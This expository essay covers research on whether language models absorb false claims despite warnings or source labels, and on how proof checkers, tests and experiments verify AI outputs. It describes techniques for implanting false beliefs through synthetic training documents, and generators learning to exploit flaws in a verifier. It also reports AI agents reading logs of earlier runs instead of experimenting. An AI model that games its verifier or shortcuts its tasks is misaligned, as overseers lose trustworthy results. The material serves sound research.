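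DeepMind could also give AlphaGo Zero the exact rules of Go. With them, the program could list every legal move, calculate the position that followed, and score the final board without human judgement. It could therefore search ahead for a better move than its first choice, and play millions of games, which required only computing time. Formal proof shares some of these advantages, which helped the theorem-proving system AlphaProof. Medicine has none of them, because nobody has an exact simulator of a patient, a trial of a preventive drug can take years, and a drug that prevents heart attacks may cause strokes, so there is no single score to maximise.

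The rules of Go are also a human invention, but people cannot be wrong about them in the way that doctors were wrong about extra heartbeats. The player who surrounds more territory wins because the rules define winning that way.

### Human examples as a starting point and as a ceiling

In Go, imitation alone limited how well a network could play. The network that only copied people fell behind the one that practised, although it had learned from amateurs and might have done better with professional games. AlphaGo Master learned from human examples and then practised, and it surpassed human strength. It lost to AlphaGo Zero, which used no human examples, but that loss doesn't settle whether starting from human examples did any lasting harm.

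Language models have so far needed human text as a starting point. R1-Zero and the models in *Absolute Zero* used no human solutions during practice, but they all began with a model trained on text. The pass@k experiments suggest that this starting point still limits what models usually find through practice, even if the limit is not absolute.

An experiment in Go could test whether human games only give a system a starting point or also limit how strong it becomes. Researchers would take two copies of the same network, start one with random weights, and first train the other on human games. Both would use the same search and no hand-designed features. Each copy would then train by playing against itself until neither improved. If human games are only a starting point, the copies should end up equally strong. If the copy that began with human games stopped at a lower level, and extra exploration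 did not help, the human games would be limiting it.

A language model trained only by practice, starting from random weights, would probably fail, so researchers would have to vary the human text instead. They could train two models from scratch on the same text, except that one version often states a false rule about what one programming function returns. Both models would then practise on the same programming problems, with a computer running their code to check it. If the misled model caught up, the false rule would have done no lasting harm to its performance. If it stayed behind, the researchers could use pass@k, which measures how often at least one of k attempts is correct, to see whether the model ever made a correct attempt that training could reinforce.

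The misleading text should also contain a second falsehood, on a subject that none of the problems touch, such as whether a drug prevents heart attacks. Practice might correct the model's belief about the function but not its belief about the drug.

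## Does marking a claim as someone's statement keep a model from believing it?

Suppose engineers trained a language model on articles that praise the useless heart drug, and every article began with a notice that its claims are false. Judging by recent experiments, patients who asked the model about the drug would probably still get the answer that it works. This is a problem for any plan that relies on labels, including Bengio's plan to record human statements as communication acts.

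"Believe" describes behaviour here. A model believes a claim to the extent that it asserts the claim, reasons from it and sticks to it when someone objects.

### Labels in a prompt

Models handle labels fairly well when the labels are in a prompt. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, gave false facts to Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in a marked part of its prompt. When the model gave an answer that agreed with a false fact, it almost always named the prompt as its source. On simple questions, only 9 per cent of its answers used the fact as if it were the model's own knowledge.

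Even in a prompt, though, models can confuse what someone believes with what is true. *Belief in the Machine* (2024) introduced the KaBLE benchmark, which tests this with true and false statements. For example, a user might write that they believe the drug prevents heart attacks, then ask whether they believe it. The right answer is yes, although the drug is useless. A model that answers no has addressed whether the drug works instead of whether the user believes it does.

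The published version of the study, in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (November 2025), tested 24 models on 13,000 questions. GPT-4o correctly confirmed that users held a belief 98.2 per cent of the time when the belief was true, but only 64.4 per cent when it was false. Models did better when the false belief belonged to a third person, such as James or Mary. Failing to acknowledge that someone holds a false belief is the opposite of gullibility, but it would also be a fault in Scientist AI, which has to answer separately whether a claim is true and whether someone believes it.

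Repetition can also outweigh a source's credibility. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models conflicting information from invented sources. The models preferred governments and newspapers to individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible source's information could reverse this preference. Thirty articles that all rely on one study could have the same effect.

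### Training on documents that carry a warning

Labels are much less effective in training data. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. For each fact, a language model wrote about 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, set in a world where the fact was true. The researchers then trained Llama on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

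One of the false facts was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To see how far the belief spread, the researchers asked the trained model to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Llama used most of the implanted facts in tasks like these. Telling it that it had just been trained on something false lowered its belief only slightly. Training implanted absurd facts less firmly. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text.

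The team then put a warning at the top of every document, saying that someone had inserted the document into the training data to make models believe something false. A longer version also listed which parts were false. Both warnings weakened belief in the absurd facts but had little or no effect on the plausible ones. When asked about the documents directly, models easily recognised them as false, so they could read the warnings but learned the claims anyway. The claim that a drug prevents heart attacks is plausible, so a warning might do little to stop a model from learning it.

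The researchers did prevent the belief by training the model on conversations instead of documents and beginning each conversation with an instruction to pretend that the false facts were true. When a conversation lacked that instruction, the trained model stated the real facts. Slocum and colleagues suggest that training had changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. The same instruction at the top of a document did not fully work. A warning about a text therefore seems to matter less than whether the model learns the text as something it would say in its own voice.

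Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, tested warnings on Qwen3-8B by placing notices before and after each document. Some of the documents came from an earlier study by Mayne and colleagues, who named the effect *negation neglect*. One set describes the singer Ed Sheeran winning the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and another describes an invented dentist in Portland. The notices were emphatic, and one described its document as "wholly imaginary from beginning to end". Penman also used shorter training runs on 24 invented novelists and on a mixed set of 50 other invented subjects.

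The table gives the percentage of answers that treated the planted content as false. It also covers two ways of training without notices, which the next part explains.

| Training | Sheeran | Dentist | Novelists | Mixed set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents without notices | 22 | 30 | 1 | 7 |
| Documents with notices | 22 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Goggles, "fictional" version | 94 | 76 | 89 | 94 |
| Goggles, version that names a source | 99 | 90 | 93 | 98 |
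| In-context distillation | 95 | 100 | not tested | not tested |

On average, 9 per cent of answers treated the content as false with notices, compared with 15 per cent without them. The notices gave no consistent protection, but the dentist result varied so much between runs that the difference doesn't show that notices do harm.

The way language models learn probably explains this. A notice may be a few dozen words long, while the document below it has hundreds of words that a model can predict more easily if it assumes the claim is true. Training does not check whether the claim is true. A model could in principle learn the document and the notice together, as a story that comes with a warning. Penman reports that Mayne and colleagues found such a solution, but that it was unstable and further training eventually moved the model away from it.

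Correcting a document works better than attaching a warning to it. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. The police had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them with allegedly lighting fires on purpose. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained copies of a Qwen model on the posts, on corrected versions, or on neutral text. The copies trained on the false posts asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with three after the corrected posts and one after neutral text. But someone had to know the correct figures to write the corrections. Contextualization also rewrites the text, but it can be done without knowing whether the claim is true.

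### Changing the update instead of the text

Penman's alternative changes how the model learns from the documents instead of adding notices to them. Training uses a *gradient*, which measures how changing each adjustable number in the model would change the penalty for mispredicting the text. A program then moves the numbers in the direction that lowers the penalty. Penman's module, *Goggles*, adds a correction to the gradient before the program uses it.

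The original network stays fixed, and only small adapters attached to it learn. If W is a fixed matrix in the network and A and B are the adapter's two much smaller matrices, an input x produces the output

Wx + BAx.

For each word or word fragment, Goggles takes the input x, the gradient arriving at the adapter's output, and the adapter's current contribution BAx. It averages its results over the document to get a correction r. The program then updates A and B using g + r, where g is their ordinary gradient. Afterwards, engineers can use the adapter without Goggles.

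Goggles itself has to learn what correction to make. Penman trained it by repeating three steps:

1. The original model answers questions about a planted claim while its prompt explains that the claim is fictional. A program stores the probabilities that the model gives to possible next words.
2. A fresh adapter learns from documents about the claim, without notices, through Goggles.
3. The model with this adapter gets the same questions without the explanation. The program adjusts Goggles to bring the model's probabilities closer to the stored ones.

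The program minimises the sum D(claim) + D(unrelated), where each D is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term covers questions about the planted claims, and the second covers unrelated questions, which the model should answer as it did before. Penman used about 40,000 documents on 4,000 subjects and four of the document sets by Mayne and colleagues, and kept the Sheeran and dentist sets for testing. This took about 12 hours on 16 graphics processors.

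Once trained, Goggles worked on documents it had never processed. Penman's main figure is that about 91 per cent of answers treated the content as fictional, which is close to the average over both versions of Goggles. The version that marks content only as fictional averages 88 per cent. The other version teaches the model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, planted the content as a test. The resulting model named Redwood as the source in 79 per cent of the answers that rejected the dentist story, but in only 10 per cent of those that rejected the Sheeran story, and never in answers to neutral questions.

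In-context distillation did about as well as Goggles on the two sets where Penman tried it. It trains the model on the documents and, at the same time, on answers from a copy of the model that has been told the documents are fictional. It needs new questions and answers for every subject, whereas Goggles can be reused. Neither method measurably lowered the model's scores on two general tests of science and truthfulness.

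Penman also claims that the effect persists when further training pushes the model towards the false claim. In the Sheeran and dentist tests, the model kept rejecting the claims through 656 training steps, although Goggles was trained on runs of at most 300 steps. But Goggles was in place for every step on the planted documents. Penman reports no run that removed it and then continued training on the same claims, so nobody knows how long the effect would last without it.

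There are other reasons for caution. The work has one author and tests one model, Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. The planted claims were all invented. Qwen3-8B also graded the answers about the novelists and the mixed set. Goggles stopped working when the model learned more slowly than it had during Goggles' training.

In the drug example, the main difficulty is deciding which documents to send through Goggles. Penman knew which ones were false and sent only those. An engineer who knew which medical articles were false would already have the answer the system is meant to find. If the engineer sent every article through Goggles, the model might also treat the sound trial report as fiction. Unlike a communication act, neither version leaves the truth of a claim open.

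### When a model learns to use a label

A model can learn to use a label if the label helps it predict other text. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) showed this with the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They gave famous people meaningless aliases and trained the model on statements such as "xyz is Cleopatra". Each statement began with one of two random strings that served as source tags. They also trained the model on separate questions and answers about what xyz did or where xyz was born. The answers always agreed with statements that had the reliable tag and never with those that had the unreliable tag.

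In a second stage, the model saw statements about new aliases, with the same tags but no questions. All of these statements were correct, but the model later answered questions more accurately about aliases whose statements had carried the reliable tag. Since the tags were random strings, the model could only have learned to treat them differently during the first stage. When statements with each tag were correct half the time in the first stage, the difference disappeared.

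The effect was small, and the data was far simpler than real text. It was even smaller, though still statistically significant, in a tiny model trained from scratch. In one test, the model was asked directly whom an alias referred to. Puzzlingly, it did better on aliases introduced by a completely new tag than on those introduced by the reliable one.

In the main version of the experiment, simple probes of the model's activity could not identify which tag had introduced an alias. The model had learned more from the reliable source but apparently kept no record of where each fact came from. If a medical journal turned out to be fraudulent, such a model would have no obvious way to find the claims it had learned from that journal and reduce its confidence in them.

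Slocum and colleagues found no similar effect in more realistic documents. They rewrote their documents to cite well-known institutions, invented ones or none, but the model believed the implanted facts just as strongly in each case. It mattered more that the documents stated the fact directly and agreed with each other. The two results may differ because the questions in Pythia's training made the tags useful, whereas discounting a source would not have helped the model predict any part of the documents about cakes.

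Ordinary training gives models little chance to learn such distinctions. *The SMeL Test* (2025) points out that models learn from unordered text without information about its sources, so they have to tell sources apart largely by style. They also rarely see several documents on one subject together, which makes contradictions hard to notice. *MAPLE* (2026) kept information such as web addresses attached to news text during training and found a modest but consistent benefit on questions whose answers vary by place. This shows that source labels can help a model choose the answer that fits a context, but not that they help it reject a false answer.

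A model can also learn a general rule about a label and apply it to claims it has never seen. Sutradhar and Roger trained Qwen3-8B on documents that each followed a tag containing a fact and always treated that fact as true. They then put new false facts in the tag. The share of answers that used these facts as the model's own knowledge rose from 9 per cent to 65 per cent after training on 100 facts, and to 86 per cent after 10,000. The model had learned to treat whatever the tag contained as true, though it abandoned those facts under pressure more easily than models trained on a single fact. Designers of Scientist AI want a label to have the opposite effect, but the result suggests that they would need many different claims to teach the model what the label means.

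### What the failures mean for Scientist AI

These experiments count against using labels alone. In all the tests of warnings, researchers took a model already trained on ordinary text and trained it further to predict words. The documents still stated the false claims as fact, without attributing them to anyone, and the model was trained to predict the warnings like any other text.

Bengio and colleagues propose to change each part of this. Their system would start without habits learned from ordinary text, every disputed claim in its data would be labeled as someone's statement, and it would be trained to estimate whether each claim is true. This training would make the label useful, as the training questions about aliases did for Pythia.

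None of the experiments tests this combination, so they neither refute nor support the whole design. Bengio and colleagues suggest first trying the method on an existing language model. The experiments make that shortcut look riskier, because the model might keep absorbing whatever it reads.

### An experiment that would test the whole design

Researchers could write a program that simulates a world with thousands of invented drugs. The program would set which drugs work, run trials on some of them, and generate articles by fictional authors who are sometimes wrong and often copy each other. Because the researchers would know all the rules of this world, they could calculate the correct posterior probability of every claim. They would use these probabilities to score the models but not to train them.

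They would then train four small models on the same events:

- Model A learns from ordinary articles and trial reports by predicting the next word.
- Model B also predicts the next word, but from contextualized records.
- Model C learns from the contextualized records with the Scientist AI objective, including the requirement to estimate whether each claim is true.
- Model D starts as a copy of A and continues training in the same way as C.

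Comparing A with B would show the effect of labels alone when a model has them from the start. Comparing B with C would show what the new objective adds, and comparing C with D would test the shortcut.

The probabilities from the earlier worked example about Scientist AI can serve as a test case. Thirty articles praise the drug, but 29 of them copy the other one, and a trial then finds no benefit. The researchers would ask each model how likely it is that the drug works, and could learn something from the kind of mistake it makes:

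| Answer | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| 0.07 | The model has weighed the trial and recognised the copying |
| 0.61 | The model has given the probability that another independent author would praise the drug |
| 0.997 | The model has counted the thirty articles as independent evidence |

An answer about one drug could match a number by luck, so the researchers would need to test many drugs with different numbers of articles, copies and trials. They should also ask how likely another independent author is to praise the drug. A model that distinguishes the two questions would answer 0.61 to this one and 0.07 to the original.

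Some of the invented drugs should belong to a field in which nobody has run a trial. The correct posterior for these drugs would often be close to the initial probability, and a model that answered confidently would have carried over more trust than its data justified.

Direct questions alone are not enough to show whether a model believes a claim. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". In direct tests, the models preferred the false capital in 95.8 to 100 per cent of cases. The models also played a game in which they answered seven yes-or-no questions about a country's capital, and a fixed program used the answers to pick one of eight cities. The program picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did after matching training on true statements.

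The smallest model also sometimes preferred the true capital in a direct test but chose the false one in a game. With half as many false statements per capital, it still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 direct tests, but those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which its choice switched from the true capital to the false one. A model could likewise output that a drug is useless when a researcher asks about it, and still recommend it. The experiment should therefore also have each model choose treatments for invented patients, using questions that don't mention whether the drug works.

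Finally, the researchers should add thousands more copies of the same favourable article and continue training. The correct probability would stay at 0.07, because copies add no evidence. If model C's answer rose anyway, its labels and new objective together would have failed to stop repetition from turning a claim into a belief.

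## How far can proof checkers, tests and experiments replace human judgement?

Researchers can score every answer about a simulated world of drugs because they wrote its rules. Nobody has such an answer key for open questions in mathematics, programming or medicine, so a designer needs another way to separate true claims from false ones. Mathematics offers the best one, because a computer can check a proof without relying on anyone's beliefs about whether the theorem is true.

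### How a proof kernel works

A *proof assistant* is a program that checks mathematics written in a formal language. In Lean, a widely used one, a theorem is a description of an object, and a proof is an object that fits the description. For example, a proof of "if A and B are true, then B and A are true" is a function that takes a proof of A and a proof of B and returns them in reverse order. Lean's *kernel* uses a fixed list of rules to check that the function's output fits the description. If the function returned the proof of A twice, the kernel would reject it.

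Other parts of Lean help to build proofs, and AI systems can write proofs too, but the kernel has to check and accept every one. Users therefore need to trust only the kernel, which is short enough that other programmers have written their own versions as a cross-check. The rate at which the kernel accepts false claims, called b in the first section, is close to zero, so a theorem with an accepted proof is almost certainly true even if the generator fails a million times for each success.

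Without a kernel to check proofs, people have to grade them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, three former winners of the International Mathematical Olympiad graded the proofs that an OpenAI model wrote in ordinary language in July 2025. A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had said that nobody could hire enough people to grade such proofs during training. OpenAI acknowledges in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it is hard to confirm research proofs are correct without experts.

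Google DeepMind's AlphaProof uses the proof checker Lean to check its proofs. A neural network suggests steps, a search combines them, and training makes the steps in accepted proofs more likely. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. Mathematicians had translated those problems into Lean by hand, and a proof of a mistranslated problem would have been worthless. A language model had translated about a million practice problems. Its mistakes did little harm, because AlphaProof could still learn from a valid proof of the wrong statement.

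### A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

The *Jacobian conjecture*, which dates from 1939, was that a function built from polynomials has a polynomial inverse whenever its Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere. The determinant measures how much the function stretches small regions around each point. For example, the function f(x, y) = (x + y², y) has determinant 1 everywhere, and its inverse is (x − y², y).

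In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a function of three variables for which this fails. He credited the company's model Claude Fable with work that led to it. *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that others had verified the result by the next morning in London.

Nobody had found such a function in 87 years, but checking one requires only computing a determinant and a few values. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) does this in Isabelle, a proof assistant with a different kernel from Lean's. Isabelle confirmed that the determinant is −2 everywhere and that the function sends three different points to the same point. The function therefore has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send that one point back to all three.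 The entry also derives counterexamples in every higher dimension, but does not cover functions of two variables. A Lean version appeared on the same day, so two separate kernels would have had to miss any mistake.

Shortly afterwards, the mathematician John D. Cook asked Claude whether most mathematicians had expected the conjecture to be true. Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample (Cook, 2026, *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*), presumably because its training text predated the discovery. An outdated belief like this can mislead a reader, but it doesn't change which proofs a proof checker's kernel accepts.

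Pesce notes in *Limits and Methods* that the published record contains the function and its certificate but no account of how the model found the function. This is a nearly complete version of the separation Popper wanted between discovery and justification.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results on long-standing problems, each with a Lean proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* puts the total computing cost at about $2,000. A much larger release on 6 October was less thoroughly checked. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results.

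OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promises Lean versions of "many of the proofs", with more to follow. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) puts the share at about 42 per cent of the main results. OpenAI warned in its repository that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in Fortnow, *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026).

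Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* reports that a sign error invalidated one manuscript and the construction that two others relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts. A proof checker's kernel would have rejected a formal proof that depended on the wrong sign.

The two dependent manuscripts show how an error spreads when unchecked results build on each other. Another manuscript in the collection claims that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) points out that the manuscript's proof relies on two other new, unconfirmed results from the same release. If either is wrong, the claim is unproved. Gao and colleagues propose recording what each piece of knowledge was derived from, which would let a program flag such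 claims as soon as an error was found.

The best-supported major result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. A 199-page paper claims to prove that the function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Before this, nobody could rule out zeros from any strip of fixed width. The result has a Lean proof, and Leech and colleagues link to a replication of the formal check. The theorem's statement takes up nine lines and uses the standard definition of the function from Lean's mathematical library, so a sceptic needs to understand only those lines rather than the whole paper.

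Mathematicians have confirmed much less of the remainder. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory, and found that seven were relevant and only one was formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. The three withdrawals are weak evidence of how many errors remain, since few people have read the other papers closely.

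OpenAI produced Lean proofs of its later results faster. On 16 October its models disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how slow certain computations must be, and the company had a Lean proof the next day. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* adds that three outside computer scientists will still lead a review.

### Whether the formal statement is the right one

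A proof checker's kernel confirms that a proof establishes a statement, but someone still has to confirm that the statement expresses what its author meant. In Lean, for instance, dividing by zero gives zero by convention, so a textbook theorem that 1/x is never zero is false unless its author excludes x = 0. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because any conclusion can be proved from them and the kernel will accept the proof.

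On 10 October Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in OpenAI's collection matched the original problems. Earlier, in September, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI's model spent about 88 hours on the solution and 17 on formalizing and verifying it. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge then found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written paper.

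According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If Hansen is right and there are two proofs, the theorem is true, but the Lean check does not cover the proof in the paper that mathematicians are reading, which could still contain an error.

As a precaution with the Jacobian counterexample, Ramos and colleagues proved in Isabelle that the entries in their formal determinant are the ordinary partial derivatives of the function. This ties their definitions to ones that many mathematicians use, and whose faults would probably have been found by now. A reader still has to check the remaining definitions, such as that of a polynomial inverse. Lean's public leaderboard divides the work in the same way. A program checks the solutions, but new problems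 go through a careful review before they are accepted.

The gap is wider when a theorem is supposed to describe something outside mathematics. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) used machine-checked proofs for claims about language models. One theorem concerns a hypothetical question about a researcher's 2021 study. An honest model should almost always report the study's conclusion if the study exists, and almost always decline to answer if it doesn't. A model whose answer depends only on the question cannot do both, because the two probabilities would add up to more than 1.

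The theorem is correct. Mason and Anand say it also holds for a system that looks things up, as long as its supervisor sees only text. But they acknowledge later in the paper that such a system can answer differently depending on whether it finds the study. No kernel could catch this mistake, because it is in the commentary and not in the theorem. Mason and Anand themselves say that the substantive question is whether the definitions faithfully represent real systems.

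A kernel also can't determine whether a result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had found existing solutions in the literature, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems, explained that "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution.

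### Programs and their tests

Programs are easy to run, so engineers usually test them on examples instead of proving them correct. A program that calls every year divisible by 4 a leap year will pass tests on 2023 and 2024, but it is wrong about 1900. A passed test therefore establishes less than a proof accepted by a kernel.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) shows what a generator can do with a good automatic score. A language model proposes changes to a program, an evaluator scores the result, and the best programs become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needs. A computer can check the method exactly by working through the algebra, so nobody has to judge whether it looks sensible.

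AlphaEvolve also produced a rule for assigning jobs to computers in Google's data centres. Its evaluator was a simulator built from past workloads, so a good score meant that the rule would have worked well on those workloads. Only real use could show whether it would keep doing so. Google reported that the rule recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources. DeepMind says the method's main limitation is that it needs an automatic evaluator.

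Tests can also reject correct programs. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems in which a model's fixes for real bugs in open-source software must pass tests that the software's own programmers wrote. Reviewers had approved the problems before their release. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 82 of them (59.4 per cent) had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is at least 16 per cent of the whole set. The rate among the other 362 is probably lower, because the auditors chose problems on which models did badly.

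A test of this kind might require the original programmer's exact wording for an error message, even though the bug report never mentioned it. The audit also found that some of the problems had appeared in the models' training data. A model that has memorized the original fix can pass such a test while an equally good solution fails. To that extent, the score measures how closely a solution resembles the original programmer's.

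### ARIA's test of AI scientists

Experiments can settle questions that proofs and programs can't, but it is much harder to find out whether an AI system is good at experimenting than whether it is good at proving or programming, because a system that appears to discover a law of physics may simply remember it. Rowstron and Chadha (2026), of the British research funder ARIA (Advanced Research and Invention Agency), avoided this problem in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* by inventing worlds with unfamiliar laws.

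They built five virtual worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal inference, each with about five hidden rules and three to six simulated instruments. Human beliefs about nature don't help in these worlds because the rules differ from those on Earth. Their system, Albert, gives a language model separate roles. After some initial exploration, a theorist proposes hypotheses and experiments, a director chooses which to test, and a technician runs the experiment without changing the plan. Albert has up to 24 hours to submit a theory.

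In the best of three runs, GPT-5.5 found all five rules of chemistry, whereas Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. Gemini found every causal relationship, and GPT-5.5 missed one. In ecology, genetics and physics, neither model found more than three of the five rules. Rowstron and Chadha tested models from early 2025 to mid-2026 and report a large improvement over the last six months of that period.

These scores measure how many true rules a model found but not how many false ones it claimed. A model that finds three rules and invents two gets the same score as one that finds three and invents none. In the terms of the first section, the scores measure something like completeness but not soundness. Other language models did the grading, and people checked many of their results. The graders had a list of known rules to compare each theory with, which made the task fairly easy, but no such list would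 exist for a real discovery.

The virtual worlds also leave out much of what makes laboratory work difficult. Everything in them is observable, the instruments never break, and an experiment takes a moment. Each test of the drug in the first section takes years and thousands of patients, and people have to decide which tests are worth the cost and the risk. An AI system can design the trial and analyse the results, but it can't shorten the time needed to see which patients have heart attacks.

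### What an imperfect verifier accepts

Tests and experiments can accept wrong proposals and reject correct ones, so how much an accepted proposal should be trusted depends on the generator that produced it. Suppose a generator makes 10,000 proposals, and a verifier accepts 95 per cent of the correct ones and 5 per cent of the wrong ones.

Suppose a verifier checks 10,000 proposals and accepts 95 per cent of the correct ones and 5 per cent of the wrong ones. If 10 per cent of the proposals are correct, it accepts 950 correct proposals and 450 wrong ones, so 68 per cent of those it accepts are correct. If only 1 per cent are correct, it accepts 95 correct proposals and 495 wrong ones, so only 16 per cent of those it accepts are correct. To raise that 16 per cent to 95 per cent while still accepting the same 95 correct proposals, the verifier would have to accept only about one wrong proposal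 in 2,000.

Test errors matter most for a generator that makes bold guesses, which separating creation from verification is supposed to permit. If a laboratory tested thousands of unlikely compounds with a 5 per cent error rate, most of its apparent successes would be false positives.

A second test helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose both tests have the error rates above, and the system keeps only proposals that pass both. The table gives the chance that a kept proposal is correct. In the third row, half of the wrong proposals that pass one test do so because of a flaw both tests share, so they always pass the other.

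| Verification | If 10% of proposals are correct | If 1% are correct |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 68% | 16% |
| Two tests with independent errors | 98% | 78% |
| Two tests that share a flaw | 79% | 26% |
| The same test twice | 68% | 16% |

### When the generator checks itself

Many AI systems use a language model to check a language model's work. This can help only if checking an answer is easier for the model than producing it. Researchers call the improvement from selecting among a model's answers the *generation–verification gap*.

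In the pass@k experiments of Yue and colleagues, a perfect verifier that picked a correct attempt out of 256, whenever there was one, would have raised the base model's score by almost 59 percentage points. The gain is smaller when a model does the selecting. *Mind the Gap* (Song and colleagues, 2024) measured how much models improve by filtering their own answers, and found hardly any improvement on factual trivia questions. A model can check a sum by working backwards, but it has no comparable way to check a remembered fact, because it would consult the same memory.

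Asking a model how confident it is may give a misleading guide to whether its answer is correct. Mason and Anand put factual questions to models from four open families and compared their stated confidence with their accuracy. When a correct answer and a fabricated one were paired at random, the correct one had the higher stated confidence only 28 to 36 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The uncertainty in the models' word-by-word probabilities ranked the pair correctly about 76 per cent of the time. But this measure was misleading for citations, because the models produced fabricated ones with more certainty than real ones.

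Using a different model as the checker may not make the check more independent, since both models may have learned the same false beliefs from the same articles. People can catch a shared error about a drug, for example, only if they learned about the drug from another source, such as its trial.

### Searching for the verifier's mistakes

The calculations above assume that wrong proposals pass by chance. A generator that can try repeatedly, or that learns from the verdicts, is more likely to get one through. If every wrong attempt has an independent 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one has passed is just over 50 per cent after 14 attempts at an impossible task, and over 99 per cent after 100.

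Training adds to the problem because it makes the model produce more of whatever the verifier accepts. If the verifier accepts 5 per cent of wrong answers and the model is right 1 per cent of the time, 84 per cent of the rewarded answers are wrong. If those wrong answers share a feature, such as a phrase that makes the verifier more likely to accept them, the model will learn to produce it.

Rowstron and Chadha ran into a simpler version. In early runs, some agents could see the logs of previous attempts and tried to read them instead of experimenting. The researchers consider this reasonable, since old logs are evidence, but it meant the runs were no longer independent, so they isolated each run.

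They designed a second task in which luck could produce misleading results. Albert had to find the best recipe for a material by adjusting 40 ingredients, and every measurement included random error. If 100 recipes all have a true quality of 70 and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 5, the highest of the 100 readings will be about 82.5 on average, even though that recipe is no better than the others. A system that kept the recipe with the highest reading would be selecting for error. A second measurement of that recipe would average 70 and expose the mistake.

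In Rowstron and Chadha's task, the final score came from the simulator without the random error, so a lucky reading did not raise it. Real laboratories have no error-free simulator, but they can follow the same principle by confirming a result with a separate measurement from the one used to select it. Programmers do something similar when they hide some tests from the system that writes the code.

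Giving Albert more tools did not reliably help. When the models could write and run their own programs, Gemini 3.1 found the best materials on average, but it used about 159 experiments per run, while GPT-5.4 used about 35. Experiments after the first 15 reduced the score. More searching also makes it more likely that a lucky reading will look like a discovery, unless the system repeats the measurement.

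### Passing a claim through a tool

AI agents often call other programs, or *tools*, and treat whatever comes back as an observation. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, argue that this confuses how a claim arrived with why anyone should believe it. In their example, an agent calls a tool named "risk expert", which is another language model, and the tool returns "High risk". Although nobody has measured any risk, the agent's software files the reply as an observation, and the agent bases its decision on it.

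Their rule is that a step strengthens a claim only if it adds a new observation or a new rule of inference that someone has validated. They divide tools into *observers* (such as sensors and database queries), *computations* (such as sorting a list) and *generators* (such as language models). The results of observers and computations may count as observations, but those of generators may not. They prove that if a system treats all three alike, and lets the results affect which claims it accepts, then a generated claim can end up supporting itself.

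Romanchuk and Bondar's proof is short and follows almost directly from its assumptions, and they offer no experiment. But the diagnosis is useful because software can enforce the remedy. Labelling the risk expert as a generator prevents the system from treating the expert's opinion as a measurement.

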